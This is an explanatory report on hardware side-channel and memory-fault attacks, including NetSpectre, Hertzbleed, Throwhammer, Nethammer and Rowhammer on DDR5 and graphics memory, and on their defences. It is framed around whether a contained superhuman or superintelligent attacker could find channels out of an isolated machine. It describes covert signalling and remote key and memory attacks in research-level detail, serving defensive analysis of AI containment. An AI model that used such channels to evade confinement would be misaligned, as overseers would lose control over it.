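NetSpectre's attacker can only measure a tiny signal repeatedly, while an attacker running code on the machine can also enlarge it. Schwarzl and colleagues repeated the cache effect until a difference of nanoseconds had grown to about a millisecond. Because the number of measurements needed falls with the square of the signal's size, 5 to 40 measurements per bit were enough, compared with NetSpectre's million. Cloudflare has since added hardware protection to separate customers' memory, and The Hacker News reports that Cloudflare found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw.

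Several other Spectre-type attacks appeared in 2026, and they too depend on running code on the target:

- SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major variants on these chips. On one of them they read the operating system's memory at 338 bytes per second, fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in a tenth of a second.
- Interrupt Injection, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gets past existing defences on Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News' *CPU Security* page, it uses a program without special privileges that strikes between the moment the processor cleans up its predictions and the moment the operating system relies on them. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that it read Linux's password file in 18 minutes.
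- Branch Target Reuse targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code into processor instructions while a program is running. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists browsers, programming-language runtimes and the core of the operating system among the targets. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, describes its use against Linux.

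The requirement for local code is easier to meet than it sounds, because a browser runs code from almost every page it opens. A machine that runs no outside code avoids these faster attacks but is still exposed to NetSpectre, which leaks a few bits per hour.

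## Power use turned into timing: Hertzbleed

Constant-time code controls how many clock cycles a program takes, but not how long each cycle lasts. In 2022 researchers showed with the Hertzbleed attack that the length of a cycle can depend on the secret a program is handling, so a program can take the same number of cycles for every key and still reveal the key through its response time. Hertzbleed is a strong counterexample to the premise that shielding each channel separately protects the whole computer, because the leak starts in power use, a channel that defenders already knew about and had guarded.

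*Power analysis* means working out a secret from the electricity a device draws while handling it. Paul Kocher first discussed it publicly in 1998, and for years it required a physical probe on a device such as a smart card, so a server in a locked building seemed safe. Later processors had built-in power meters that software could read, so attackers no longer needed a probe. Linux then stopped ordinary programs from reading the meters, and Intel added noise to the readings.

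Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hertzbleed* that an attacker can learn about a processor's power use without a probe or a meter. Processors monitor their own power use and change speed in response, and anyone who times a server's answers can detect the change. An Intel team, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), found the same effect independently. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack*, their paper, points out that physically isolating the machine is not enough to prevent it.

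### From data to frequency

The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f.

- α is the switching activity, the share of the circuit that flips in each cycle.
- C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each flip moves.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency, in cycles per second.

The data affects α. Replacing 0000 with 1111 flips four bits, while replacing 0101 with 0101 flips none. The number of bits that differ between two values is their *Hamming distance*. The number of ones in a value, its *Hamming weight*, also affects power use.

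Processors constantly adjust their voltage and frequency, a technique called *dynamic voltage and frequency scaling* (DVFS). They slow down to save energy when they have little to do, and to stay within power and heat limits under heavy load. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an Intel i7-9700 ran a heavy job at 4.5 GHz for about eight seconds, then dropped to between 3.9 and 4.0 GHz, where it used the 65 watts it was designed to sustain.

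Once a chip is at its power limit, a rise in α forces V² × f down. Voltage falls roughly in step with frequency, so V² × f is roughly proportional to f³. If the data raises switching activity by 1%, the frequency therefore has to fall by about a third of 1%, for example from 3.00 to 2.99 GHz. (This simple estimate ignores the power a chip uses even when nothing switches.) For a program that takes a billion cycles,

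1,000,000,000 / 3.00 GHz = 333.3 milliseconds

1,000,000,000 / 2.99 GHz = 334.4 milliseconds.

The instructions and the cycle count are identical, but the second run takes 1.1 milliseconds longer. Intel's chips change frequency in steps of 100 MHz, so a chip averages 2.99 GHz by running, for example, at 3.0 GHz for 90% of the time and 2.9 GHz for the rest.

### Measuring the conversion

Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran the same instructions on every core of a processor, changing only the data. When the i7-9700 processed a 64-bit value, it switched between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the value contained more ones. The number of ones, called the Hamming weight, changed the power reading by up to 1.11 watts, out of about 27. The number of bits that differed between successive values, called the Hamming distance, changed it by up to 0.75 watts, and the two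 effects were additive.

The researchers found this pattern on six Intel processors, from the 8th to the 11th generation of the Core series, and a similar one on AMD's Ryzen chips. They could not reproduce the attack on two older Intel desktop chips, which never ran above their base frequency with more than one core active.

Liu and colleagues showed the conversion by timing 2.8 billion multiplications, using zero as one of the numbers in some runs and a pattern of alternating ones and zeros in others.

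| Power limit | Power use | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to reach | depends on the data | same for both |
| 8 watts | same for both | depends on the data |

With the limit in force, an observer could no longer tell the two numbers apart by measuring power, but could do so by measuring how long the computation took. A defender who checked only the power draw would have concluded that the leak was gone.

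### A private key in 36 hours

Wang and colleagues used the effect to steal keys from SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open network. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. The server holds a 378-bit private key and works through it one bit at a time whenever a client sends a message.

A client who already knows the first few bits can construct a malformed message to test the next one. If that bit differs from the bit before it, the calculation produces a zero, and nearly every value after that is also zero. Otherwise, the calculation continues with large, varied numbers. Working on zeros takes less power, so the processor runs faster and the answer comes back sooner.

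SIKE's check for malformed messages worked, but it ran at the end of the calculation, after any processor speedup had happened. The attack doesn't contradict SIKE's security proof, because the proof doesn't cover how long the server takes.

The team set up servers running two SIKE libraries, Cloudflare's CIRCL and Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH, and attacked the servers from another machine on the same network. Both libraries were written to run in constant time.

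| | CIRCL | PQCrypto-SIDH |
|---|---|---|
| Identical requests sent together | 300 | 1,000 |
| Time for all answers, if the calculation gets stuck | at most 660.2 ms | at most 1,556 ms |
| Time for all answers, if it doesn't | at least 662.5 ms | at least 1,558 ms |
| Time to recover the whole key | 36 hours | 89 hours |

The researchers repeated each measurement 400 times and took the median. After recovering 364 bits, they found the last 14 by trying all 16,384 combinations. Both attacks recovered the full key. The attack on Microsoft's library got one bit wrong and then corrected it, which was possible because later messages have no effect after a wrong guess, and this reveals the error.

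The attack on CIRCL took at least 364 × 400 × 300 requests, or about 44 million. The 2.3-millisecond gap was more than three times the network's round-trip time of 0.688 milliseconds, whereas NetSpectre's cache signal was under 100 nanoseconds. The team tested only a local network, but a gap that size would probably be measurable over the internet too.

### How special was SIKE?

Hertzbleed is limited mainly because frequency responds to power averaged over milliseconds, or millions of cycles. A secret bit that affects only a few operations barely changes that average. In SIKE, a guess about a single bit could lead to many thousands of high-power or low-power operations, which is rare in other programs. Cloudflare and Microsoft stopped the attack by rejecting malformed messages before the calculation instead of after it.

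Mathematicians then broke SIKE itself without using timing. The researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, now describes SIKE as insecure and deprecated, and says that ordinary users probably don't need to do anything and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to change its processors' internal code. In its *Software Developer Guidance for Power Advisory* (2022), Intel acknowledges that all its processors are affected, rates the severity as medium, and refers developers of encryption software to its guidance.

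The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein thinks this response was far too relaxed. He argues on his blog, cr.yp.to (2023), that the leak is not specific to SIKE. Researchers have been recovering many kinds of secrets from power measurements for decades, and he says the only safe assumption is that the same information now leaks through frequency. In June 2022, he and Billy Bob Brumley predicted that attacks on other software would follow.

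They did follow, though most were less practical. In *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (2023), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues attacked two more encryption programs over a network:

- Against Classic McEliece, another method designed to resist quantum computers, they recovered the secret inside one encrypted message in 17.5 days.
- Against a careful implementation of ECDSA, a very common signature method, they found a measurable signal but estimated that collecting enough data to steal the key would take over 200 days.

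Both calculations are so quick that ordinary requests could not push the processor to its power limit. The team used a server that accepted many requests through each connection, but they don't claim that anyone runs such a server. Bernstein replies that an attacker could supply part of the load with other work, keeping the processor so close to its limit that small changes in the target's power use push it over. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements of such an attack.

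Liu and colleagues attacked Intel's dedicated instructions for AES, the standard method for encrypting bulk data. On one machine they recovered a complete key in about 25 hours, but their attacker already controlled the operating system and could lower the power limit to make the processor throttle. They considered key recovery infeasible for an ordinary program without that control because it would take too many measurements.

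The AES result still matters for a defender who expects parts of the system to be compromised. Some processors have *secure enclaves*, protected areas meant to keep secrets even from the operating system. Liu and colleagues recovered 14 of the 16 bytes of a key inside an enclave in about 100 hours. The two missing bytes leave at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly.

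Researchers are still extending this work. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes a frequency attack that recovered hints about intermediate values in lattice-based encryption, the family that includes Kyber, the first post-quantum encryption method that NIST selected. The survey also notes that the channel is hard to exploit because it is coarse.

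Bernstein was right that the leak extends well beyond SIKE. But the published attacks over a network are slow and need favourable conditions, so they aren't yet a reason to assume that every server's keys are compromised. A superhuman hacker might need far fewer measurements, and nobody has shown how few would be enough.

### Stealing pixels through the graphics processor

The most practical result in the follow-up involved graphics processors, not encryption. On many chips, the graphics processor shares a power budget with the main processor, so when it uses more power, the main processor has to slow down.

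A web page can embed a page from another site and ask the browser to apply visual effects to it, but the browser doesn't let the embedding page read the result. Wang and colleagues built a page that enlarged a single pixel of the embedded page and applied an effect that used more power for a white pixel than for a black one. Their page measured how fast an unrelated loop ran on the main processor, because drawing the effect took about 61.2 milliseconds for either colour.

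On seven combinations of hardware and operating system, the attack took between 0.86 and 3.07 seconds per pixel and got fewer than 10% of the pixels wrong. At those speeds, reading a region of 48 by 48 pixels takes between 33 minutes and about two hours. The victim has to keep the attacker's page open, and a site can prevent the attack by refusing to let other sites embed its pages. In May 2023 Chrome's developers were still deciding whether to patch the browser.

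This result is worse for the defender than the attack on SIKE in one respect, because the secret was on the graphics processor and the attacker timed a harmless program running elsewhere. Making the sensitive calculation run in constant time doesn't help if its power use changes the speed of other programs.

A hostile program already inside the machine can also use the effect on purpose to send data. In the original Hertzbleed experiments, one program signalled to another on the same machine by switching between high-power and low-power work, at 30 bits per second with an error rate of 0.03%. The receiving program read the processor's frequency directly, without special privileges.

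### What the defences cost

The defences act at different points in the chain from data to timing.

| Defence | What it protects | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject malformed messages first | SIKE only | 5% for CIRCL, 11% for PQCrypto-SIDH | Wang and colleagues |
| Turn off frequency boost | all software, in most ordinary settings | one large job took 6% longer but used 24% less energy | Bernstein |
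| Masking | only the software that somebody rewrites | one version of Kyber ran about 4 times slower | Bernstein |
| Add random noise | slows the attacker down | medium | Liu and colleagues |
| Set the frequency from an estimate of power that ignores the data | all software | high, and needs new hardware | Liu and colleagues |

Turning off boost is probably the best option for a machine that holds important keys. When Wang and colleagues did so, their processors stayed at the base frequency and the leak disappeared. They still advised against it because of the loss of speed, which the first version of their website called "extreme". Bernstein objected that they gave no numbers. He takes the 6% in the table from the software engineer Aleksey Shipilëv's measurements of a single job on a 32-core AMD chip, and other chips could lose more. The i7-9700 has a base frequency of 3.0 GHz but sustained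 about 3.95 GHz in the heavy test, so without boost a job limited by processor speed would take roughly 30% longer. That slowdown might be too much for a cloud company, but it matters little for a server that only signs documents.

Intel disagrees that boost is the cause. In a statement quoted in HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, the company said that throttling leaks information "regardless of whether turbo boost is enabled or not". The two positions are compatible because a normally configured chip with working cooling rarely reaches its power limit at base frequency, but an attacker who controls the operating system can lower the limit until it does. Running permanently at the lowest frequency would stop that attack too, but it would slow the chip much more than disabling boost.

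Masking breaks the link between the secret and the power use. The program replaces each secret bit s with two bits, a random r and r ⊕ s, and never handles s itself. Each of the two looks random on its own, as a message encrypted with a one-time pad does. But real circuits can leak information about both together, and Bernstein cites an attack that used neural networks to break masked versions of Kyber. That attack relied on detailed power measurements, while Hertzbleed reveals only averages over milliseconds, so masking probably works better against Hertzbleed. But programmers have to add masking to each program separately, and they are unlikely to do so for every pixel on a web page.

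AMD suggests masking too, along with replacing keys regularly. A key that changes every day would have expired before the 36-hour attack on CIRCL finished, but a server's long-term identity key can't change that often. Intel's *Mitigation for Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* describes how one of the company's encryption libraries injects random noise after every fixed amount of data. This only slows the attacker down, as random network delays do.

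Sending answers on a fixed schedule hides the leak from someone who can only time those answers. The schedule has to allow for the slowest calculation at the lowest frequency the processor might drop to. But the attack on Chrome shows that every other response from the same chip needs a fixed schedule too, or an attacker can time an unprotected service to learn about the protected one. Running the secret calculation on a separate device avoids this, provided the device doesn't share a power budget with anything the attacker can time.

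### A shield in the wrong place

A filter on the power cable could not have stopped the attack on SIKE, because the attacker did not need to measure power at the cable. The processor's power use affected how long its computations took, and the attacker could measure that time over the network connection, which the owner had to keep open. Shielding one channel does not stop a leak if the machine can convert the signal into another form and send it out through a permitted interface.

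The premise that defenders can secure channels one by one is therefore false as stated. A weaker version holds, because the converted signal still has to leave the machine through some channel. Defenders have to limit what each outgoing channel reveals about every secret in the machine, whichever component the signal started in. They also have to test this under the heaviest load and the lowest power limit an attacker could arrange. Testing each component separately would miss the interaction between the graphics processor and the main processor.

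The water pump's controller is fairly easy to protect. Its designer can choose a chip that runs at one fixed speed, give it far more power and cooling than it needs, and limit it to ten requests a second, compared with about 450 a second in the attack on CIRCL. A cloud server is much harder to protect because its owner wants to run the processor close to its power limit to get the most work for the money, and rents out the rest of the chip to strangers who can measure timing on it.

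## Memory errors caused by network traffic: Throwhammer and Nethammer

NetSpectre and Hertzbleed read secrets but don't change the target's data. In 2018 two research teams independently used network traffic to change the contents of another computer's memory. Their attacks, Throwhammer and Nethammer, cause Rowhammer errors, which had previously required running the attacker's own code on the target machine. A limit on how fast data can leave doesn't stop these attacks, because they don't need to send anything out.

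### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit called the memory controller has to *refresh* every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds, by reading it and writing the same value back. The cells lie in rows, often 8 kilobytes each, and the controller has to open a whole row to read any part of it.

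Opening a row suddenly changes the voltage on a wire, which slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows and makes them leak charge faster. Doing this once is harmless, but opening the same row hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes can drain so much charge from a nearby cell that the controller misreads it. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back, and the error stays until a program overwrites it.

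Researchers first published this effect in 2014. *Nethammer* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which errors began at 139,000, 110,000 and 43,000 accesses per refresh period. Opening and closing a row takes about 46 nanoseconds, so a refresh period of 64 milliseconds allows nearly 1.4 million accesses.

Each refresh undoes the attacker's progress, so a Rowhammer attacker who is too slow never flips a bit. NetSpectre's attacker, by contrast, can work slowly and average the measurements over months.

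The processor's cache is another obstacle, because when a program reads the same address repeatedly, normally only the first read reaches the memory. An attacker with a program on the machine can use an instruction that removes the data from the cache, but a remote attacker needs another way to make repeated reads reach the memory.

### Throwhammer

In *Throwhammer*, Tatar, Krishnan and colleagues used remote direct memory access (RDMA), which speeds up networks in many data centres. RDMA lets a network card read and write a server's memory directly, so the processor doesn't have to handle every packet.

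The attacking client repeatedly requests data from two addresses in a buffer it has permission to use. Each time, the server's network card opens the corresponding memory rows, and errors appear in other rows that the client isn't permitted to access. Many servers have an *IOMMU*, hardware that restricts a network card to its assigned memory, but it doesn't prevent these errors because the card accesses only the buffer.

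The attack needs very fast traffic. Suppose a bit flips after 300,000 reads from each of two addresses within one refresh period. Even in perfect conditions, the attacker needs

2 × 300,000 / 0.064 seconds = 9.375 million packets per second.

The team's 10 Gb/s network carried 11 million packets per second, only just above this figure, and they got one flip after 701 seconds. At 40 Gb/s the network carried 52 million, and in 30 minutes the team flipped 464 different bits in one pair of memory modules and 185 in another. Both pairs were DDR3, an older type of memory even then, and the team knew from an ordinary Rowhammer test that both were vulnerable.

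Tatar and colleagues then used the flips to take control of memcached, a program that many large websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Memcached links some stored items into chains, where each item holds the address of the next. A flip in one of these addresses can lead the program to a counterfeit item the attacker hid inside an ordinary one. The attacker can then read and write other memory through normal requests. The attack doesn't rely on a software bug, since the address was correct when memcached stored it.

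Only about 1.2% of possible flips are suitable for this. The team found one in 5 minutes on the first pair of modules and 19 minutes on the second. However, the RDMA version of memcached at the time lacked the commands that made the attack predictable, so the attacker had to fill the memory with items and rely on chance. With this method, 0.2% of flips from 0 to 1 gave the attacker control and 0.5% crashed the program.

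RDMA clients are usually other machines in the same data centre, so a stranger on a home connection probably couldn't launch this attack, but a hostile customer of a cloud company might be able to.

### Nethammer

Lipp and colleagues did without RDMA, and made the server's own software do the hammering. The operating system runs much the same code for every packet that arrives, so a flood of tiny packets makes it use the same memory over and over again. On some versions of Linux, one function ran six times per packet. For a 500 Mb/s connection, the team calculated

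1,024,000 packets per second × 6 × 0.064 seconds = 393,216 accesses per refresh period.

That is well above the numbers in the earlier experiments. (The calculation leaves out the gaps between Ethernet packets, which would lower the result by about a quarter.)

These accesses reach the memory only if something keeps the data out of the cache. The network software might deliberately remove the data, or use memory that the processor never caches. The third possibility is Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which cloud companies can use to stop one customer from filling a shared cache. If CAT confines the network software to a very small part of the cache, the software keeps pushing out its own data.

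| Machine | What kept data out of the cache | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop (Intel i7-6700K) | a non-standard network driver | one every 350 milliseconds |
| Server (Xeon E5-1630 v4) | CAT at its tightest setting | 45 an hour |
| Server (Xeon D-1541) | CAT | between 0 and 11 in the first four hours, depending on how the controller closed rows |
| Phone (LG Nexus 4) | possibly uncached memory | none in 12 hours |

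The desktop result is the most dramatic but least realistic, because the team replaced the normal driver with one that removed data from the cache. The server results needed an unusual CAT setting. The phone's network adapter carried less than 16 Mb/s, which was far too slow.

The attacker can't choose where the errors fall. In the tests, the errors crashed programs, froze the whole machine, and once stopped anyone from logging in. One machine would no longer start, probably because a flipped bit had made a program overwrite part of the operating system with its data.

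An attacker who wants to do more than cause damage can improve the odds of a useful flip by filling the memory with valuable data. For example, Lipp and colleagues consider a server that tells browsers whether a website's security certificate is still valid. The server stores "V" for valid and "R" for revoked, and the two letters differ by a single bit. If records of 100 bytes each fill the memory, a random flip has a 1 in 800 chance of making a revoked certificate valid again. At 45 flips an hour, that would take about 18 hours on average, assuming that no other flip crashed the server first.

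### Does the target have to run the attacker's code?

Of the conditions anonymousaisafety lists for Rowhammer, the most important is that the target has to run the attacker's code. The commenter says that researchers who call an attack remote mean it runs as a script in a browser, and that all other attacks use a program somebody downloads and runs on the target.

The claim is wrong about Throwhammer and Nethammer, and the commenter contradicts it later in the same comment by describing Nethammer as an attack that needs no code on the target. Many other attacks do fit that description. The Hacker News' *New JavaScript Exploit Can Now Carry Out DDR4 Rowhammer Attacks* (2021) describes one called SMASH, which runs from JavaScript.

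Running no outside code therefore prevents most Rowhammer attacks, but not all. The commenter's more general rule of asking what the attacker can control works better, because an RDMA client controls which rows the server opens.

### Knowledge and time

The commenter also says that the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, and where in memory to aim. That was only partly true in 2018. Tatar and colleagues didn't know where the server had put its buffers, but Linux automatically places large buffers in big continuous blocks, which let them hammer the rows on both sides of a target. They found the weak cells by storing data in memcached and reading it back. They needed to know in detail how memcached arranges its items, but a superhuman hacker could probably learn that from a copy of the program.

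A Nethammer attacker needs even less knowledge, because they don't choose which memory locations to corrupt. The attack still works only if the target has vulnerable memory and one of the three ways to bypass the cache.

Another condition is time, anywhere from minutes to days, and the 5 and 19 minutes for memcached are within that range. The time doesn't have to be uninterrupted. On an otherwise idle Xeon D-1541 server, Lipp and colleagues counted 11 flips in four hours. With the same memory setting and other work keeping the processor 35% busy, they counted 27 in 15 minutes, a rate nearly 40 times higher.

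### Error correction, scrubbing and voting

*Error-correcting memory* (ECC) stores a few check bits with each small block of data. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three or more are wrong, it may change a bit that was right and pass bad data to the program without warning.

Neither team reported an attack on a server with ECC. If F flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

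F² / (2W).

Suppose Throwhammer's 464 flips had been in 1 GB of memory with ECC on every 8 bytes, or about 134 million blocks. The expected number of double errors is

464² / (2 × 134,000,000) ≈ 0.0008.

ECC would almost certainly have corrected every flip. Lipp and colleagues agree that it would probably make their cache-eviction attack very unlikely to succeed, but note that many cloud companies rent out servers without it. The formula is also a reason for defenders to be cautious, because ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double errors.

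*Scrubbing* means regularly reading the memory and correcting single errors before a second one occurs in the same block. The commenter argues that this works best on a small system, and a small memory can indeed be scrubbed more often. At 1 GB per second, hardware can scrub 1 MB in a millisecond, while 64 GB would take over a minute.

Reading a row also recharges it, so scrubbing every millisecond would leave the attacker time for only about 22,000 accesses. That is about half the lowest number in the experiments that Lipp and colleagues cite, though newer chips may need fewer. Many small controllers avoid the problem by using static memory, which doesn't store bits as charge that leaks away.

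The commenter also suggests using three computers that compare their states and vote. Weak cells are in different places on different chips, so the same bit is very unlikely to flip on two machines. If 464 random bits flipped in each of two 1 GB memories, the chance that any bit flipped in both would be about 1 in 40,000. Three identical computers therefore work well against Rowhammer, although an attacker could still crash two of them and leave the third with no other computer to compare its state with.

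Nobody tested scrubbing or voting in the two network papers, so the evidence for them here comes from calculations rather than experiments.

### Rate limits and crashes

Rate limits are the commenter's best answer to Nethammer. At six accesses per packet, a server that received fewer than about 112,000 packets a second would stay under 43,000 accesses per refresh period. The pump controller, with its limit of ten requests a second, would receive less than one packet per refresh period, or about four accesses, which is too few to hammer a row however intelligent the attacker is.

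The limit has to count packets, because an attacker can send a huge number of very small ones without using much bandwidth. It also has to be in a separate device in front of the server, because a server that discards packets itself has already used its memory to handle them. Authenticated encryption has the same problem, since the operating system still does some work on a packet with a wrong tag.

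A rate limit is much less attractive on an RDMA network, which exists to move data quickly. Throwhammer's packets are also valid requests from an authorised client, so a switch that drops only unexpected traffic would let them through.

The commenter compares Nethammer to an especially hostile radiation environment and expects most flips to crash the target. This fits what Lipp and colleagues saw. However, an attacker can fill the memory with certificates beforehand and check afterwards whether one of them has changed, which has no equivalent in radiation.

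### Guard rows

Tatar and colleagues proposed a defence called ALIS, which puts at least one unused row on each side of the network buffers. Bit flips can still happen, but they fall in rows that contain nothing important.

Neighbouring rows are hard to find because memory controllers spread data across the chips in complicated patterns. Two addresses that are adjacent in a program's memory may be in rows far apart. ALIS works out the real layout, then chooses buffers whose neighbouring rows it can leave empty.

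With ALIS in place, long periods of remote hammering caused no bit flips outside the buffers. Memcached lost almost no speed, and another data store, HERD, handled 0.4% fewer requests. The defence adds little overhead because it protects only the memory that outsiders can use, about 5 MB for memcached.

One guard row may be too few. Lipp and colleagues cite evidence of flips eight or more rows away from the hammered one. In their own test with local code, a server with a built-in Rowhammer defence had no flips in the rows immediately next to the hammered ones, but about as many as before in rows further away. Wider guard zones would use more memory, but the amount seems acceptable for such small buffers.

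ALIS doesn't cover Nethammer either, because the hammering happens in the operating system's own code and data, not in an RDMA buffer. Lipp and colleagues say this needs a new isolation scheme.

Throwhammer shows that conversion can also work inwards. The client has permission only to read a buffer, but the memory chip turns those reads into changes elsewhere in memory. A defender who checks only what each request is allowed to do will miss this, because the effect also depends on the physical layout inside the machine.

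### Newer memory

Memory manufacturers responded to Rowhammer with *target row refresh* (TRR), in which the chip or the memory controller looks for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a few rows, so local attackers learned to get around it by opening many at once.

DDR5, the current generation, has better versions of TRR, some built-in error correction, and a refresh period of 32 milliseconds instead of 64. At first these changes seemed to help. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on DDR5, ZenHammer, worked on only one of ten modules. But in *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested, and got full control of a normally configured computer in as little as 109 seconds.

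Both DDR5 attacks require the attacker's code to be running on the machine. All 15 devices in the Phoenix test came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, but SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* warns against assuming that other makers' memory is safe. It reports that refreshing the memory three times as often stopped Phoenix but reduced speed by 8.4%.

Graphics card memory is vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack on it and caused about 16 flips per gigabyte. NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC, which was a good defence against so few errors. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) opened the rows that cause flips more often than the decoy rows used to evade TRR. It caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards.

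At that rate, ECC starts to fail as the formula predicts. On the most vulnerable card, the team found about 94,000 flips in a region of 16.8 million blocks. Random flips should produce about 265 double errors, and the team found 306, plus two triple errors.

They made these counts with ECC off. On another card with ECC on, they caused about one error an hour that ECC couldn't correct, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. They also took control of the system despite ECC, partly because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. GPUHammer and GPUThor both require the attacker to run a program on the graphics card, which a cloud customer may well be able to do. The team tested ordinary graphics memory, not the high-bandwidth memory in NVIDIA's largest AI chips.

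### Attacks without local code since 2018

In *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in DDR3 and DDR4 memory from a device plugged into a desktop computer's expansion slot or Thunderbolt port. The device hammered the memory without help from code on the computer, although the team had first used such code to find the weak spots in the DDR4 memory. An IOMMU didn't prevent the flips.

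The difficulties Dumitru and colleagues had suggest that network attacks have become harder. The DDR4 module they attacked flipped bits only if they hammered at least eight rows, and they had to control the gaps between requests in steps of 8 nanoseconds. Packets crossing a network would probably not keep such precise timing. They also expect that the attack would not transfer directly to server processors, which answer requests from attached devices out of the cache. A network card is also an attached device, and Tatar and colleagues ran Throwhammer on desktop processors, so Throwhammer might not work on many real servers.

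One newer claim of an attack over a network alone comes from Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*. The target is a server that trains an AI model by collecting updates from many phones or other devices. An attacker plays carefully designed sounds to the devices' microphones, or shows patterns to their cameras, so that the updates keep changing the same parts of the model. In simulations, about 70% of the updated parts were the same from one round to the next. The server might then open the same memory rows often enough to flip bits.

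The attack is very far from practical because it needs updates to arrive so quickly. Yuan and colleagues measured how many accesses a DDR4 module could withstand on a separate test bench, and compared that with the most updates its bandwidth would allow. They call this comparison "a feasibility criterion rather than a deterministic guarantee". The lowest threshold they measured was 115,000 accesses. At a repetition rate of 70%, the server would have to process about 164,000 updates in 64 milliseconds, or 2.6 million a second. With 50 devices, the most they simulated, each would have to send over 50,000 updates a second, and real devices train on new data before sending each update.

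Throwhammer and Nethammer remain the main evidence that network traffic alone can flip bits, but they show this only on memory and settings that a careful defender can avoid.

### Counting every access

TRR fails because it tracks only some rows. A new standard called PRAC makes the memory count how often each row is opened and alert the system when a count gets too high. The memory counts all accesses, whether they come from a local program, a graphics card or a network. This comes close to the bounded-surface ideal because the defender limits the physical cause of the errors instead of trying to recognise each new attack.

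Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says the industry has approved PRAC for future DDR5 and for LPDDR6, an upcoming low-power memory, but current DDR5 systems don't support it. Marazzi and colleagues also consider per-row counters necessary. The counters must trigger a refresh before the weakest cell flips, so manufacturers need to know how many accesses that cell can withstand.

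Counting can also create a side channel. When a row reaches its limit, the memory has to pause normal work to refresh the neighbouring rows. An attacker's program may notice the delay and could use it to learn how other programs are using memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) deals with leaks that Rowhammer defences introduce.

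## Whether a list of channels can be complete

As the row counters show, a defence against one unwanted effect can create another. If this keeps happening, defenders may never finish listing the ways into and out of a machine. Whether they can depends on what they are listing, and the two sides of this dispute often have different lists in mind:

- *Carriers* are the kinds of physical thing that can take a signal across a boundary, such as radio waves, sound, electric current and objects that people carry.
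- *Paths* are the routes through a particular building and machine, such as a power cable, a cooling pipe or a badly fitting door.
- *Effects* are events inside the machine that can change what travels along a path, or that incoming signals can trigger. For example, a processor may slow down when it handles certain data.

Most of MIRI's seven channels are carriers, while Rowhammer and Hertzbleed are effects. Discovering a new effect doesn't add an eighth channel to the list, because the effect still needs a carrier to connect it to the outside.

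Known physics gives a nearly complete list of carriers. An unknown carrier would have to interact with ordinary matter strongly enough for a computer to send it and a spy's equipment to detect it, but so weakly that no physicist has noticed it. Known exotic carriers are of little use to a spy. Neutrinos, for instance, pass through any wall, but a computer can't produce a useful beam of them and the detectors usually weigh tons. A more realistic danger is that a defender leaves out a known carrier because it is slow, as MIRI did with magnetic fields, and then relies on the shortened list to protect a small secret.

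Inspectors can list every path at a particular site, but the list stays complete only until something adds a path, such as a visitor's phone or a new maintenance link. An inspector who listens for suspicious signals can also miss a hidden transmitter that stays silent during the inspection.

A defender can block a path without naming it. Gwern's essay on how hackers think, *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, retells the story of a burglar who wanted to get into a hotel office with a guarded door. He broke into the suite next door and cut through the wall with a drywall knife. Nobody could list every place where a burglar might cut a hole, but the office had only four walls, a floor and a ceiling, and strengthening those would have protected against all the possible holes.

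The list of effects is much harder to complete. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't list every possible game. Suppose a chip has only 20 internal effects, any of which might influence any other. There are 20 × 19 = 380 possible one-step conversions, and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 chains that link three different effects. Most would do nothing useful, but the defender would have to check them. A modern processor has far more than 20 effects, and part of its design is secret.

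Athalye (2024), an MIT doctoral thesis, calls timing leakage an emergent property because it can arise from subtle interactions between hardware and software anywhere in a system. The thesis uses formal verification to build systems that provably don't leak through timing. This is probably the most promising way to deal with the list of effects, since a proof covers every interaction in its model, including those nobody thought to check. But the model has to include the right physics. A proof that measured time in clock cycles would not rule out Hertzbleed, in which the cycles change length.

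### The cross-layer argument

Omohundro's point that Rowhammer falls between the layers of a chip's design also applies to whole systems, including the people who run them. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, argues that a superintelligent attacker would exploit the gaps between all these layers.

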